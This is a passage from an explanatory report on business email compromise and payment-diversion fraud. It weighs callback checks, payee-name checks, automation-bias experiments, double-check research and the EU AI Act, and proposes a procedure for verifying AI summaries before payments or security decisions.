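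The number on file may be right but lead to the wrong phone. In a SIM swap, a criminal persuades or bribes someone at a mobile phone company to move a victim's number to the criminal's own SIM card, and then receives the victim's calls and texts. The FBI received 971 complaints of SIM swapping in 2025, with losses of $17.4 million, and complaints have fallen slightly each year since 2023. It received far more complaints of business email compromise, 24,768. The SIM swap count can't supply a value for *c*, because criminals also use SIM swaps to collect login codes, a company may never discover that someone diverted its call, and criminals can redirect a line in other ways. A supplier's main office number at least isn't exposed to SIM swaps.

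J.P. Morgan gives an example in which an employee calls a supplier's accounts department on a genuine number to check new bank details. The person who answers doesn't know about the change and emails the chief financial officer, whose mailbox a criminal controls. The criminal approves the change, and the person on the phone confirms it in good faith. The employee used a separate channel, but the answer came from the compromised mailbox. J.P. Morgan advises speaking to the person responsible for the change. The employee should also ask how that person knows the details are right.

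An employee who reads out the new account number and asks, "Is that correct?" is asking a leading question. Someone who is busy, or who assumes that a colleague arranged the change, can easily say yes. It is better to ask whether the supplier has changed its bank account, and then have the supplier read the number from its own records while the employee compares it with the email. The employee should confirm the amount the same way. These questions don't help if the criminal is on the line, because he wrote the false details and can recite them.

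A criminal who has read a supplier's email may know that its customers confirm changes by phone. J.P. Morgan warns that the criminal may call first, so that the employee thinks the callback has already happened. The bank sometimes calls its own customers to ask whether they used a trusted number to check a payment, and such a call is easy to imitate. The bank tells customers who receive a suspicious call to hang up and contact their usual team on a number they trust.

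### Cloned voices and faces

Recognising a colleague's voice used to be fairly good evidence of who was calling, but software can now imitate a voice from recordings. The FBI's annual report mentions criminals who use cloned voices to request wire payments. It counts 135 complaints of business email compromise in which the victim reported a link to AI, with losses of 30.3 million dollars, or about 1 per cent of the losses from this fraud. These complaints include AI-written emails as well as cloned voices. The true share is probably higher, since victims can report AI only if they notice or suspect it.

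The best-known case is a video-call fraud that Hong Kong police described in February 2024. The British engineering firm Arup later confirmed that it was the victim. An employee in its Hong Kong office received a message in the name of the chief financial officer about a confidential transaction and suspected phishing. The employee then joined a video call with what appeared to be the chief financial officer and other colleagues, all of whom were imitations. The call removed the employee's doubts, and the employee made 15 transfers totaling about 200 million Hong Kong dollars (25 million US dollars). The employee discovered the fraud after contacting head office.

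The employee was right to doubt the message, and a meeting with several familiar people must have seemed a much stronger check than a phone call. But the criminals arranged the meeting, so it was no more independent than the message. The employee learned the truth by contacting head office through a channel the criminals had not supplied. Contacting head office that way before the first transfer would probably have prevented the loss.

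A cloned voice is much more dangerous on an incoming call than on one the employee places herself. On an incoming call, the voice and the displayed number may be her only evidence of who is calling, and a criminal can fake both. When she dials a number from her own records, the phone network normally connects her to the person who holds it. She doesn't need to recognise the voice of the supplier's finance manager, whom she may never have spoken to before. Cloning can still make a diverted line harder to notice, but it doesn't let a criminal divert the line.

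In its 2025 warning about false bank support, the FBI tells people to hang up, verify the correct number and call it themselves rather than trust caller ID. Its December 2024 notice on criminals' use of generative AI gives similar advice and suggests that families agree on a secret word to identify one another. A company could also use a secret word to verify urgent requests from executives, but would have to agree on it outside email.

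Advice from before these tools became common needs a small correction. The FBI agent who recommended a phone call also told Nacha in 2021, during a session called "The Deep Fake", that "human contact" could defeat many of these frauds. A convincing imitation can now feel like human contact, but the advice still holds if the employee calls a number she already has or meets the person face to face. The FBI's *Business Email Compromise*, a web page archived in 2020, already recommended checking payment requests in person where possible.

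### Does the call work in practice?

A good reason to call is that a criminal would then have to take over two channels, but neither this argument nor the FBI's loss figures show how many frauds the calls stop. A company that avoids a loss by phoning its supplier has little reason to file a complaint, so the figures probably omit it. The total loss also combines companies that never called with companies that called the wrong number.

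Individual cases show that asking through an independent channel can expose a fraud. In April 2025, a city government office in Oregon sent more than $6 million to a false account. According to the FBI, IC3's recovery team found that the account had already received money from another fraud in March. The recipient's bank asked the sending bank whether the payment instructions were valid and learned that they were not. The sending bank was then able to recall the money.

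The inquiry worked because it went from one bank to another and bypassed the false instructions. But it came after the payment, and only because investigators already knew about the account. The case is good evidence that such an inquiry can expose a fraud, but it does little to show what an accounts department achieves by phoning every supplier that changes its bank details.

J.P. Morgan's examples help find weaknesses in a procedure, but they are short scenarios without names or dates, so they can't show which mistake is most common. The FBI agent's view that a phone call defeats many of these frauds deserves some weight because he had spent 19 years at the Bureau. But an investigator mostly sees frauds that succeeded, so he can often tell that a call would have helped without knowing how often ordinary calls fail.

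Courts decide who should bear a loss, not how reliably phone calls detect fraud. In *Arrow Truck Sales v. Top Quality Truck & Equipment* (2015), a buyer received conflicting payment instructions by email and wired about 570,000 dollars to a criminal. A federal court in Florida held that the buyer should have phoned the seller to confirm the instructions, and that the buyer should bear the loss. The ruling gives companies a strong financial reason to call.

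Surveys have a similar limit if they ask only whether a company has a callback rule. In another of J.P. Morgan's scenarios, a company dismisses its bank's warning about a payment because it assumes staff followed the procedure, then learns that a junior employee skipped the call. If surveyed, both a manager and the employee who made the payment could sincerely say that the company confirms changes by phone.

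A controlled test could measure the effect directly. With the suppliers' agreement, a company could send its own staff false requests for new bank details and record whether they called, which number they used, whom they asked and whether they stopped the payment. It could show some teams a phone number on the payment screen and make others look it up. The company could then estimate *s* and *m*, but not *c*, because it wouldn't be taking over anyone's phone line.

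Phoning the bank immediately after discovering a false payment can still save some of the money. In 2025 IC3's recovery team handled 3,900 cases involving 1.16 billion dollars in attempted theft and froze 679 million dollars, or 58 per cent. This figure covers only cases the team took up, so it doesn't describe every victim's chances. Calling the supplier before paying is much better, because even in these cases a large share of the money was not frozen.

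### What payee-name checks add

When a customer in Britain sets up a payment to a new account, most banks run a check called Confirmation of Payee. The customer enters a name along with the account details, and her bank asks the recipient's bank whether that name belongs to the account. Her bank then tells her that the name matches, nearly matches or doesn't match, or that it couldn't be checked. A European Union regulation has required banks in the euro area to offer a similar check since October 2025.

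The answer comes from the recipient's bank, which the sender of a fraudulent email normally doesn't control. The check runs even if an employee skips the phone call. In the first row of the invented example, if the check stopped half of the frauds that got past the callback, the share that passed would fall from 11.8 to 5.9 per cent.

The bank's name check may stop far fewer fraudulent payments if the employee copies the name from the fraudulent invoice. The criminal would then have supplied both the name and the account, and the bank could correctly report a match. She should enter the supplier's legal name from her company's own records. Even then, a criminal may have opened an account under a very similar name. A match also doesn't establish that the supplier asked for the payment or that the amount is right.

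A mismatch is more informative, but people can explain it away. Companies trade under names that differ from their legal ones, and a criminal can write in advance that the new account belongs to a parent company. In a Missouri case from March 2025, the FBI found that more than 1.3 million dollars meant for a house purchase had gone to an account owned by the victim of another scam. That account was presumably not in the title company's name, so a name check might well have produced a warning. But if the false email had described the owner as the title company's agent, the buyer would still have needed to call the title company on a number they had before the email arrived.

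## Do rules, training and second reviewers make people check?

An organisation can tell its staff to check AI summaries, train them to do it, or have a second person check as well. The European Union's AI Act includes related duties for certain systems. Researchers have tested these remedies in simulators, hospitals and offices, and a plain rule or reminder had very little effect.

### Rules and reminders

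After finding that students relied on an automated aid they knew to be imperfect, Skitka ran a second flight simulation to see whether better instructions would help. This time 144 students flew four flights with the aid, which failed to report six events and gave six wrong directives. As before, the gauges and map were always right.

Skitka told one group of students that they could check the aid's directives against the gauges and map, and told two other groups that they must. One of these two groups first learned that people tend to over-rely on such aids, what omission and commission errors are, and how to avoid them. For half of the students, the word "Verify" appeared on the screen with every directive.

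| What the students heard in training | Wrong directives followed, out of six |
|---|---|
| They could check | 3.84 |
| They must check | 3.31 |
| They must check, and why people fail to | 2.59 |

The third group did significantly better than either of the others. The first two groups did not differ significantly, so the rule alone had no measurable effect, and neither did the "Verify" prompt. The second and third groups both heard the rule, so the improvement probably came from learning about the errors. The third group still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives.

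None of this reduced omission errors. The students missed an average of 1.85 of the six unreported events, and about half missed at least one, whatever their training. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version of the study, also reports that the training reduced commission errors but not omission errors.

A likely reason is that people can check a wrong directive, but a missing alert, like a line left out of a summary, gives them nothing to check.

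The students also flew immediately after the training, so the experiment can't show how long the benefit lasts. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* concluded that training and instructions cannot prevent automation bias. This is consistent with Skitka's result, in which the best training reduced one kind of error but had no effect on the other.

### Seeing the aid fail

People may learn more from watching an aid fail than from being told that it can. *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008) tested this with 24 engineering students, one of whom was later excluded. They used a version of the space-capsule simulation that Manzey also used in later experiments. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. In training, half the students also saw the aid miss two of ten faults,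 while the other half saw it handle all ten correctly.

The students then worked for 100 minutes, during which 14 faults occurred. The aid did not report the tenth and thirteenth faults, and it gave a wrong diagnosis for the last one.

| | Only warned | Had seen the aid miss faults |
|---|---|---|
| Readings opened per minute before a fault | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first unreported fault | 80% | 18% |
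| Overlooked the second unreported fault | 22% | 18% |

The students who had seen the aid miss faults watched the system more closely and were much less likely to overlook the first unreported fault. By the second unreported fault, the other group had nearly caught up, presumably because they had learned from the first that the aid could miss faults. Each group had only about ten people, but the difference at the first unreported fault is statistically significant.

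The experience did not make students check the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly. When the aid offered a diagnosis, both groups opened about 60 per cent of the readings needed to confirm it, compared with 93.5 per cent in Manzey's later experiment. When the diagnosis was wrong, 74 per cent of the students followed it, with almost no difference between the groups. About four in five of those who followed it had not opened all the necessary readings, and the rest had opened them all and still accepted the diagnosis.

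An earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues had the opposite pattern. Students who saw wrong diagnoses in training checked later diagnoses more thoroughly, but they didn't watch the system more closely when the aid reported nothing. People seem to lose trust in the function that failed, not in the whole aid. An employee who has seen her assistant invent a security alert may therefore distrust its alerts but still never look for missing lines. Bahner and colleagues recommend that training include a failure of each function people rely on.

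The effect can last through a session of about two hours. *Misuse of automation* (Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey, 2010) reports more results from Manzey's experiment with 88 students, in which an early failure made people less likely to accept a later wrong diagnosis. In the longest session, students who had seen the early failure opened 97.4 per cent of the readings they needed, against 92.0 per cent for the others. The gap persisted through 20 correct diagnoses. Students who had seen the failure slowly regained trust in the aid, but never to the other group's level. None of these experiments included a follow-up a month later, so it is unclear how often people would need a reminder.

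### Training against phishing

Offices have much more experience training people to recognise phishing than to check AI summaries. The largest recent trial of phishing training had discouraging results. Ho, Mirian and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, sent ten simulated phishing campaigns to more than 19,500 employees of a large American healthcare organisation over eight months. They randomly assigned employees either to one of several kinds of training, shown when someone fell for a simulated email, or to no such training.

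The trained employees' failure rate was only 1.7 percentage points lower than the untrained employees' rate. Employees who had recently completed the organisation's annual security course did no better than those who had taken it long before. Most people spent very little time on the training page. For some kinds of training material, employees who completed more sessions were more likely to fail later.

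People saw the training only after failing, and those who fail often also get more of it, so this last result may not mean that the training did harm. The small difference between the randomly assigned groups is better evidence, and it suggests that people learn little from a lesson they close as soon as it appears. By contrast, an experimenter explained the errors to Skitka's students in person, and their task began minutes later.

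The trial tested whether people would act on a fraudulent email, not whether they would compare a summary with its source or phone a supplier. Comparing and phoning are more definite steps than judging whether an email looks suspicious, so they might be easier to teach. But an organisation that just adds a slide about AI summaries to its annual course has little reason to expect much effect.

### A second pair of eyes

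Duplicating a part can make a machine far more reliable. If two parts each fail one time in ten, and fail independently, both will fail together only one time in a hundred. People who share a check are less independent than machine parts, because each knows the other is there.

Skitka tested this in the same experiment as the training. Of the 144 students, 48 flew alone and 96 flew in pairs. The pilot steered and pressed the buttons, while the co-pilot helped watch for events and worked through multiplication problems. The pairs made as many errors of each kind as the students who flew alone. A co-pilot with nothing else to do might have helped more, although a second approver in an accounts department usually has other work too. Skitka adds that automation bias also persisted in a parallel simulation with pairs of pilots, but that study had no pilots working alone for comparison.

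Social loafing is people's tendency to make less effort on a shared task. Cymek, Jahn and Manzey (2016), in *Monitoring and Cross-Checking Automation*, measured it with 36 participants who ran a simulated chemical plant. One of their three tasks was to check an automated process, which came up 144 times in about 48 minutes. A full check required opening two readings. Some participants worked alone, while others believed that a partner at the next workstation was checking the same process and that only the pair's combined result would count.

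Participants who worked alone made an average of 112 full checks, or 78 per cent of the possible total. Those with a partner made 85, or 59 per cent, and checked slightly less as the session went on. Pairs reached 125 when a case counted as checked if at least one partner had checked it, which was not significantly more than one person working alone.

The loss is easier to see beside what two diligent people could have achieved. If both partners had checked 78 per cent of cases, each choosing independently, the share that at least one of them checked would have been:

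1 − (1 − 0.78)² = 0.95

That is about 137 of the 144 cases. The pairs therefore used twice the labour to get about half the gain that a second person should have brought. With so few pairs, the experiment could easily have missed a modest real advantage. The automated process never failed, so Cymek and colleagues counted people's checks, not the errors they caught.

Two later experiments included failures for participants to find. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), participants again checked an automated system while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected only the team's result to matter, while others expected feedback on their own performance afterwards.

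Participants who shared the task and expected no individual feedback made significantly fewer checks and found 25 per cent fewer failures than people who worked alone. Even the combined results of both partners were no better than one person's. Participants who shared the task but expected individual feedback checked about as much as people working alone, and pairs did better than one person.

Expecting the feedback was enough, since people were to receive it only after the experiment. This is the clearest evidence that a second checker can be worth having, and it also shows what usually goes wrong. In a typical approval process, two people sign off on a payment, and nobody ever learns which of them compared the amount with the invoice.

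The first checker can also be a machine. According to Gizmodo, people inspecting circuit boards found fewer defects when they believed a competent robot had already inspected them. An AI assistant that has reviewed an email could have the same effect on the employee who reads it next.

### Double checks in hospitals

For decades, hospitals have asked two nurses to check certain medicines, so they provide the best evidence of what happens to such a rule in daily work. In an independent double check, each nurse works out the answer without knowing the other's answer. In a primed check, the first nurse gives the second information that could influence the second nurse's answer. *Independent Double Checks*, from the Institute for Safe Medication Practices (ISMP), gives an example of a primed check in which a nurse holds up a syringe, says that it contains 5 units of insulin, and asks a colleague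 to check it.

Westbrook and her colleagues (2021) watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in an Australian children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of them.

| Check on doses that required one | Doses | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 36 | 1.0% |
| Primed | 3,296 | 92.5% |
| Incomplete or none | 231 | 6.5% |

Staff nominally followed the double-check rule for more than nine in ten doses, but almost none of the checks were independent. Doses that got a required double check did not have significantly fewer errors than those that didn't. The estimated odds of an error were 11 per cent lower, with an uncertainty range from 35 per cent lower to 21 per cent higher. Each check took an average of 6.4 minutes, or 107 hours per 1,000 doses.

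Nurses also chose to double-check 416 doses for which the rules did not require it. The odds of an error were 29 per cent lower on these doses than on those where a double-check was optional and nobody did one, a significant difference. Perhaps nurses who ask for a check because they have a doubt take it more seriously than nurses who need a second signature. But the nurses in Westbrook's study decided for themselves when to double-check these doses, so they may have asked for help when the ward was quiet and errors were less likely anyway.

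Her study included only 36 independent checks, too few to tell us much about whether independent checking works. Other hospital research also provides little evidence on this. The systematic review *Effectiveness of double checking to reduce medication administration errors* (2020) found 13 studies, only three of which separated independent from primed checks. Three of the 13 were of good quality. One of these linked double-checking to fewer errors, one found no link, and the third reported only how often nurses complied. The review concluded that there was too little evidence to prefer two checkers to one.

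Controlled comparisons give somewhat more support for using a second nurse. *Oncology nurses' beliefs and attitudes towards the double-check of chemotherapy medications* cites a classic study in which the error rate was 2.98 per 1,000 medicines with one checker and 2.12 with two. The rate fell by more than a quarter, but two nurses had to check more than 1,000 medicines to prevent one extra error, and the study's researchers doubted that the reduction mattered clinically.

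*A randomized controlled trial on the effect of a double check* (Douglass, Elder and Watson, 2018) randomly assigned nurses to single or double checks in a simulated emergency. ISMP reports that detection of a wrong vial was 54 per cent with single checks and 100 per cent with double checks, while detection of a wrong dose for the patient's weight rose from 9 to 33 per cent. Two thirds of the wrong doses therefore still got through with a second nurse checking. Checking a dose requires a calculation, rather than a comparison of the vial's label with the order.

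The same division appears outside hospitals. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2026), 198 people worked in pairs to find misrouted trains. Pairs whose members checked independently were more accurate than pairs who checked together. People were also more accurate when they only had to match two pieces of information than when they had to analyse and combine several. A second employee should therefore be more useful for comparing an invoice amount with the email than for deciding whether a summary fairly describes a long incident.

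ISMP is more optimistic than the systematic review and says that independent double checks can detect up to 95 per cent of errors. That figure comes from pharmacies, including a test with planted errors. ISMP's table of studies also includes detection rates of 58 and 33 per cent, so 95 per cent is better treated as the best case than as typical. ISMP recommends independent checks only for a few high-risk tasks, because staff who must check everything run out of time to do it properly.

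Its explanation of why even independent checks fail applies to fraud. A nurse who repeats a colleague's dose calculation will rarely make the same slip, but both may misread a confusing label. A forged email is like that label, because a second employee who reads it independently sees the same forgery. A second reader can catch mistakes caused by one person's inattention, but when a convincing email gives false bank details for a supplier, someone still has to phone the supplier to check them.

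The most favourable trial compared periods in which doctors in six emergency departments systematically cross-checked each other's patients with periods in which they didn't. AJMC's *Physician crosschecking reduces adverse events in emergency departments* reports 40 per cent fewer adverse events among the 1,680 patients when doctors cross-checked. Bejaimal and Cheung (2018), in *Systematic crosschecking between emergency physicians may decrease adverse events*, point out that most of the reduction was in near misses. But reviewing a patient's care requires doctors to think about the case, so it may be harder than a syringe check to sign off without doing.

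### What the EU AI Act requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Among other things, overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it and stop it. Providers must also enable overseers to "remain aware" of automation bias. The article does not require overseers to check any particular output against its source.

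A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, such as picking a person out of a crowd by comparing camera images with a database. The organisation using the system may not act on a match unless at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The rule doesn't cover systems that only confirm a person's claimed identity, such as a face scanner that unlocks a door for an employee. EU or national law can also waive the need for a second verifier in policing, migration, border control and asylum where lawmakers consider it disproportionate.

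The article doesn't require the second person to work without seeing the first one's verdict, although the word "separately" suggests independent checks. According to the Act's recitals, it may be enough for the system's logs to record both verifications automatically. At the hospital in Westbrook's study, such a log would have been almost complete, although only 1 per cent of the checks were independent.

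These duties do not yet apply. They were due to start in August 2026 for most high-risk systems, but an amendment that year, the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including remote biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products already covered by EU safety legislation. An assistant that summarises supplier emails will not normally count as high-risk, so an accounts department can't rely on the Act for rules on checking its summaries.

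Critics object that oversight rules give people a job they do badly. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 such policies and argued that people cannot perform the oversight the policies expect. He adds that the rules can make things worse, because an agency can defend a faulty system by pointing to the human in charge, who then takes the blame for its errors. Kahn and colleagues likewise warn that automation bias can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control an AI system. Much of the evidence in this section supports these critics. A law that only requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias resembles Skitka's best training, after which students still followed 43 per cent of the wrong directives.

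The best reply is that how well people check depends heavily on the conditions in which they do it, and that a law can require better conditions. Almost all of Manzey's students who had already seen the aid fail rejected its next wrong diagnosis. The AI Act requires organisations that use high-risk systems to give overseers the competence, training, authority and support they need, so it demands more than a named reviewer. A poor checker can also be better than none. Even in Manzey's first experiment, more than half of the students with an aid rejected its wrong diagnosis, which would otherwise have led to the wrong repair.

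This reply is a better defense of human oversight in general than of Article 14 as written, because the article sets no minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Green proposes that before a public agency adopts a system, it should have to show evidence that people can do the planned oversight. That would meet much of his objection while keeping human review, and the experiments with planted failures show that such evidence can be collected.

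### Which conditions made people check?

The strongest results came from people who had recently seen the aid make the same kind of error, and from people who expected feedback on their own performance. Both results come from controlled experiments, but the participants worked for hours rather than months.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers put professional pilots through simulated flights and made some of them accountable for their performance. This had no significant effect, so it is doubtful that an organisation can increase checking or reduce errors by adding a sentence about responsibility to its policy. Pilots who said they felt accountable, however, were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors. Careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable, so this doesn't show that the feeling caused the checking.

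Specific prompts probably help where general ones fail. Skitka's "Verify" prompt had no effect, but ISMP cites a 2010 simulation in which nurses looked for medicines meant for the wrong patient. The second nurse caught 15 per cent of these errors with a checklist that didn't mention the patient's identity, and 80 per cent with one that included an instruction to verify the patient's identifiers. Skitka's experiment and the simulation differ in much more than the wording of the prompts, but the comparison suggests that "check the account number against the supplier's file" would work better than "check this payment".

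People also need the time and the means to check. *Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a recent review, lists frequent interruptions, heavy workloads, crowded wards and the lack of a second nurse among the main reasons nurses skip the procedure. Another main reason is that they see little risk in the task, and an employee who is used to accurate summaries may feel the same way.

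## How is a verification procedure designed?

No government or standards body appears to have published a procedure for checking AI summaries before security decisions. *It is Not Yet Another Tool* cites two studies, one of Reddit discussions and one of interviews with 28 security professionals at 26 organisations. These studies found substantial use of language models, along with concerns about reliability, verification and organisational guidance.

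Finance departments have long had procedures for checking changed bank details, and most of the steps for verifying AI summaries and alerts can be taken from them. A recent official example is the NHS Counter Fraud Authority's *Payment diversion fraud* (2026), written for Britain's National Health Service. It warns that criminals use AI to clone voices and make fake videos, but it has no rule about AI summaries. Its procedure is built around a phone call, so an organisation that wants such a rule has to add a step for reading the source material.

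The table sets out one such design. "Experiment" means researchers measured something similar, "incident experience" means people learned it from real frauds, and "custom" means organisations recommend it without published evidence that it works.

| Element | Rule | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Certain actions require a check, whatever the summary contains | Custom, supported by the workload |
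| Source | The whole original, before the summary where possible | Experiments with articles and product reviews |
| Checker | The person who decides, plus a second person for large payments | Experiments in other fields, with mixed results |
| Channel | A known contact channel that nobody has recently changed | Incident experience |
| Question | The contact states the details | Custom, with indirect support from experiments |
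| Hold | Until someone confirms the request | Incident experience for holding, custom for the length |
| No answer | The hold stays and a supervisor looks for another known contact | Custom |
| Record | What the checker found, as well as the fact that they checked | Custom |

None of these experiments involved employees checking summaries of their own email, and nobody appears to have tested the procedure as a whole.

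### Which decisions need a check?

Suppose an organisation's assistants produce 20,000 summaries a day, and reading the source takes 45 seconds each time:

20,000 × 45 seconds = 900,000 seconds = 250 hours

About 31 people would have to spend their whole working day reading. If only 1 per cent of the summaries call for a security decision, the total is much smaller:

200 × 45 seconds = 9,000 seconds = 2.5 hours

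The number of summaries and the 1 per cent are invented. The 45 seconds is close to the 45.8 seconds participants needed for each correct judgement when Irons and colleagues gave them the full article. A short invoice might take less time to read and an incident record much more, but both totals would change in proportion, so full checking would still take 100 times as long.

The phone calls could easily take longer than the reading. Bank of Oklahoma's *Human behavior as a layer of defense* refers to a "60-second callback", but the employee also has to find the right person and write down the answer. If half of the 200 decisions needed a call and each call took six minutes, the calls would add ten hours a day. The procedure should therefore require calls in fewer cases than it requires reading. An employee paying a known supplier's invoice into the supplier's usual account can read the email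 and skip the call.

Security teams have even less time to spare. Practitioners quoted in *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks* said automation is essential because billions of alerts are triggered daily. An analyst can't read the full log behind every alert, but she can read it before closing an incident if a mistake would do serious harm.

The rule should name actions, because an employee can recognise those more reliably than she can recognise a "suspicious" summary. The list might include:

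- paying into a new or changed account
- changing a supplier's bank or contact details
- resetting a password or giving someone a login code because of a message
- calling a support number or following a link from a security warning
- closing or downgrading a serious incident

The written procedure of the UW System (2019), which runs Wisconsin's public universities, requires out-of-band confirmation of any request to change a supplier's contact information, name, tax number or bank details. The procedure, last revised in November 2022, exempts new suppliers, so a criminal could pose as one. Debra Richardson, who trains accounts-payable staff, recommends calls both when a company adds a supplier and when an existing supplier's details change. In *AP Fraud Bootcamp*, Richardson (2026) adds a third call to confirm that the supplier received the payment.

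### What a narrow trigger misses

A rule that triggers verification based on a summary's wording fails when the summary leaves out the important words. If a supplier's email announces a new account and asks customers to phone before using it, the summary might include the account but omit the request to phone. A rule that looks for warnings in the summary would then not call for a check. A rule based on the action would still work, because it requires a check before any payment to a new account.

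Omissions are harder to catch when they lead to no action. Suppose a bank emails a company about an unfamiliar login, and the summary describes the message as a routine account notice. The employee who reads the summary does nothing, so nothing triggers a check. An organisation can reduce this risk by turning off summaries for messages from its bank, its security team and its main software providers, so that people see the originals. If a criminal imitated one of these senders, the only effect would be that an employee read the criminal's email in full.

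Random sampling gives little protection by itself, but it can measure how often the assistant leaves out warnings. Suppose one in 1,000 of the other 19,800 summaries omits an important warning, which makes about 20 omissions a day. Reading a random 1 per cent of the 19,800 would take another 2.5 hours a day. Even if the readers missed nothing, they would find on average one of the roughly 100 omissions made every five working days. Over 50 working days, the sample would contain about ten omissions, enough for a rough estimate of how often they occur.

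### What to read, and in what order

For an email, the source is the message as the mail program displays it, with its attachments and the earlier messages in the thread. The email's code isn't a good substitute, because it can contain text that an attacker has hidden.

For an incident, the source is harder to define, since an assistant may draw on several systems. NHI Management Group, a trade site about the digital identities of software, gives the customary advice to confirm which data the assistant queried, whether it had permission to read that data, and whether the answer reflects the current state or an old snapshot. Without these checks, an analyst could find that the summary matches every log entry it cites and still not notice that the assistant wasn't allowed to search one of the systems.

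Some experimental evidence supports reading the source before the summary. In the shopping experiment by Wang and colleagues, an unfavourable AI summary lowered people's ratings by about 1.5 points on a five-point scale when they saw it before the reviews, and by about 0.6 when they saw it afterwards. (These figures are sums of coefficients from the researchers' model.) The corresponding effects of a favourable summary were about 0.3 and 0.2. An alarming security summary probably resembles the unfavourable ones, so forming an opinion from the record first may be especially useful.

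The rule is therefore more useful to an analyst judging how serious an incident is than to an employee comparing two invoice amounts. Both still have to read the summary afterwards and compare it with the source.

Employees often can't follow a rule to read the source before the summary, because the summary is what alerted them. They then have to read the source before doing anything else. For mailboxes that mostly receive invoices, the organisation can hide summaries until the reader asks for them.

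### Who checks, and who may edit the directory

The person making the decision should read the source herself. If she asks a colleague whether the email "looks fine", she is relying on the colleague's summary instead of the AI's.

Finance guidance usually calls for a second person to approve payments. In *Best Practices for ACH Electronic Payments* (2022), the Washington State Auditor's Office recommends that one employee submit a batch of payments and another release the money after checking that the transactions are accurate. Nacha's *Staying Safe with ACH* (2025) also recommends dual approval. Since experiments with second checkers have had mixed results, the second person should work without seeing the first person's answer, and both should know that they will get feedback on what each of them caught. An organisation with few staff can reserve the second check for payments above a set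 amount.

Dual approval doesn't protect the phone number used for the confirmation call. An employee who can both edit the supplier directory and make payments could enter her own number as the supplier's, change the bank details, and answer the call herself. A criminal who has stolen her password could do the same. The Washington State Auditor's Office therefore advises that people who process payments should not be able to edit the supplier file, and that only one or two employees should be able to edit bank details.

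The case for separating these rights comes from experience with fraud, and no experiment appears to have measured the effect. Two employees can still conspire, and a company with a single bookkeeper can't fully separate them. The owner of such a company could approve every change to a contact or bank account, since these changes are much rarer than payments.

### Whom to contact

The age of a known contact channel matters because a criminal may have put a false number on file before asking to change the bank account. The NHS Counter Fraud Authority tells staff to check that the details on file have not changed recently, and the Washington auditors list changes to both contact and bank details within a short time as a warning sign. Neither defines "recent" or "short". Since a criminal can wait, an organisation should choose a period of months, store the old number with the date of each change,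 and call the old number if the change was made within that period.

Published procedures differ on which channels they accept for verification. The UW System accepts a call or email to the contact on record, a number from an invoice it paid before the request, or a number found through a search engine. An email to the recorded address is a poor choice if a criminal controls the supplier's mailbox, and search results can lead to fake sites. The number from a previously paid invoice is better, provided the employee finds the invoice in her own company's records. The NHS authority suggests using the supplier's official website to confirm the number on file, which is safer than relying on the website alone.

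The Massachusetts Comptroller's *What should I Verify?* tells state agencies to verify major changes directly with the requester over Zoom, Teams or FaceTime. In the Arup fraud, an employee joined a video call with imitations of several colleagues, so seeing a familiar face is not enough. A video call is a useful check only if the employee starts it, using contact details that the organisation already had.

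A case from Baltimore illustrates why documents and incoming calls are weak evidence that a request is genuine. According to CBS News, a hacker had redirected a city supplier's payments, but the receiving bank flagged a transfer as fraudulent and returned the money. On 5 January 2021 the hacker asked the city to switch to another bank, and sent a letter and a voided cheque in the supplier's name. Someone who claimed to be the supplier's chief financial officer also phoned the finance department, and two days after the request the city paid 376,213 dollars.

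The city had a written request, supporting documents and a conversation, which were consistent because they all came from the fraudster's side. Many organisations ask for similar documents. Marin County, California, for example, requires a voided cheque or a bank letter when a supplier changes its account. These can expose a mistyped account number, but they can't replace a call the organisation makes itself.

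The returned payment should also have led to a call. The UW procedure waives out-of-band confirmation when the university contacts a company about a failed payment. The waiver is reasonable if the employee uses a number that was on file before the latest change, but in a case like Baltimore's, the latest contact details might belong to the criminal.

### What to ask

UNC-Chapel Hill's *Safely Updating Vendor Bank Accounts* (2020) gives staff a script for calling the supplier. The employee names the bank from the request and asks whether the supplier uses it, then reads out the last four digits of the account number and asks whether they are right. Both questions are leading, so a yes is weak evidence that the details are correct.

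The employee should ask which bank the supplier uses now and what the last four digits of the account number are, then compare the answers with the request. A supplier's clerk who doesn't know about the change has to look up the account or fetch someone who knows. Suppliers may not want to give a full account number by phone, and four digits are enough to make a correct guess unlikely.

Nobody appears to have tested these two scripts against each other. Indirect support comes from research on double checks, where people were more accurate working independently than checking together.

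Questions about the past can help identify the person on the line. The NHS authority suggests asking a supplier for the amounts and dates of its last three transactions. Resourceful Finance Pro's *Security best practices your A/P staff needs to follow* suggests asking for the last four digits of the former routing number, which identifies an American bank. Routing numbers are public, so it would be better to ask for the former account number. Either kind of question is a weak test if the criminal has been reading the supplier's email, because old invoices may contain the answers. The Washington auditors recommend agreeing on a passphrase that nobody stores online or sends in an unencrypted email, which avoids this problem if people follow the rule.

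### How long to hold the action

The hold has to come before the payment because a company can't count on getting its money back. Nacha says a reversal isn't guaranteed, since the receiving bank may reject it. The Washington auditors add that the receiving bank doesn't have to return money that has already left the account, and that criminals usually move it quickly.

Organizations agree much less on how long to wait. In IOFM's *Vendor Banking Change* (2025), an accounts-payable practitioner asked whether the industry had a standard hold after a change of bank details, and gave 30 days as an example. The NHS, Washington and UW procedures don't set a number of days.

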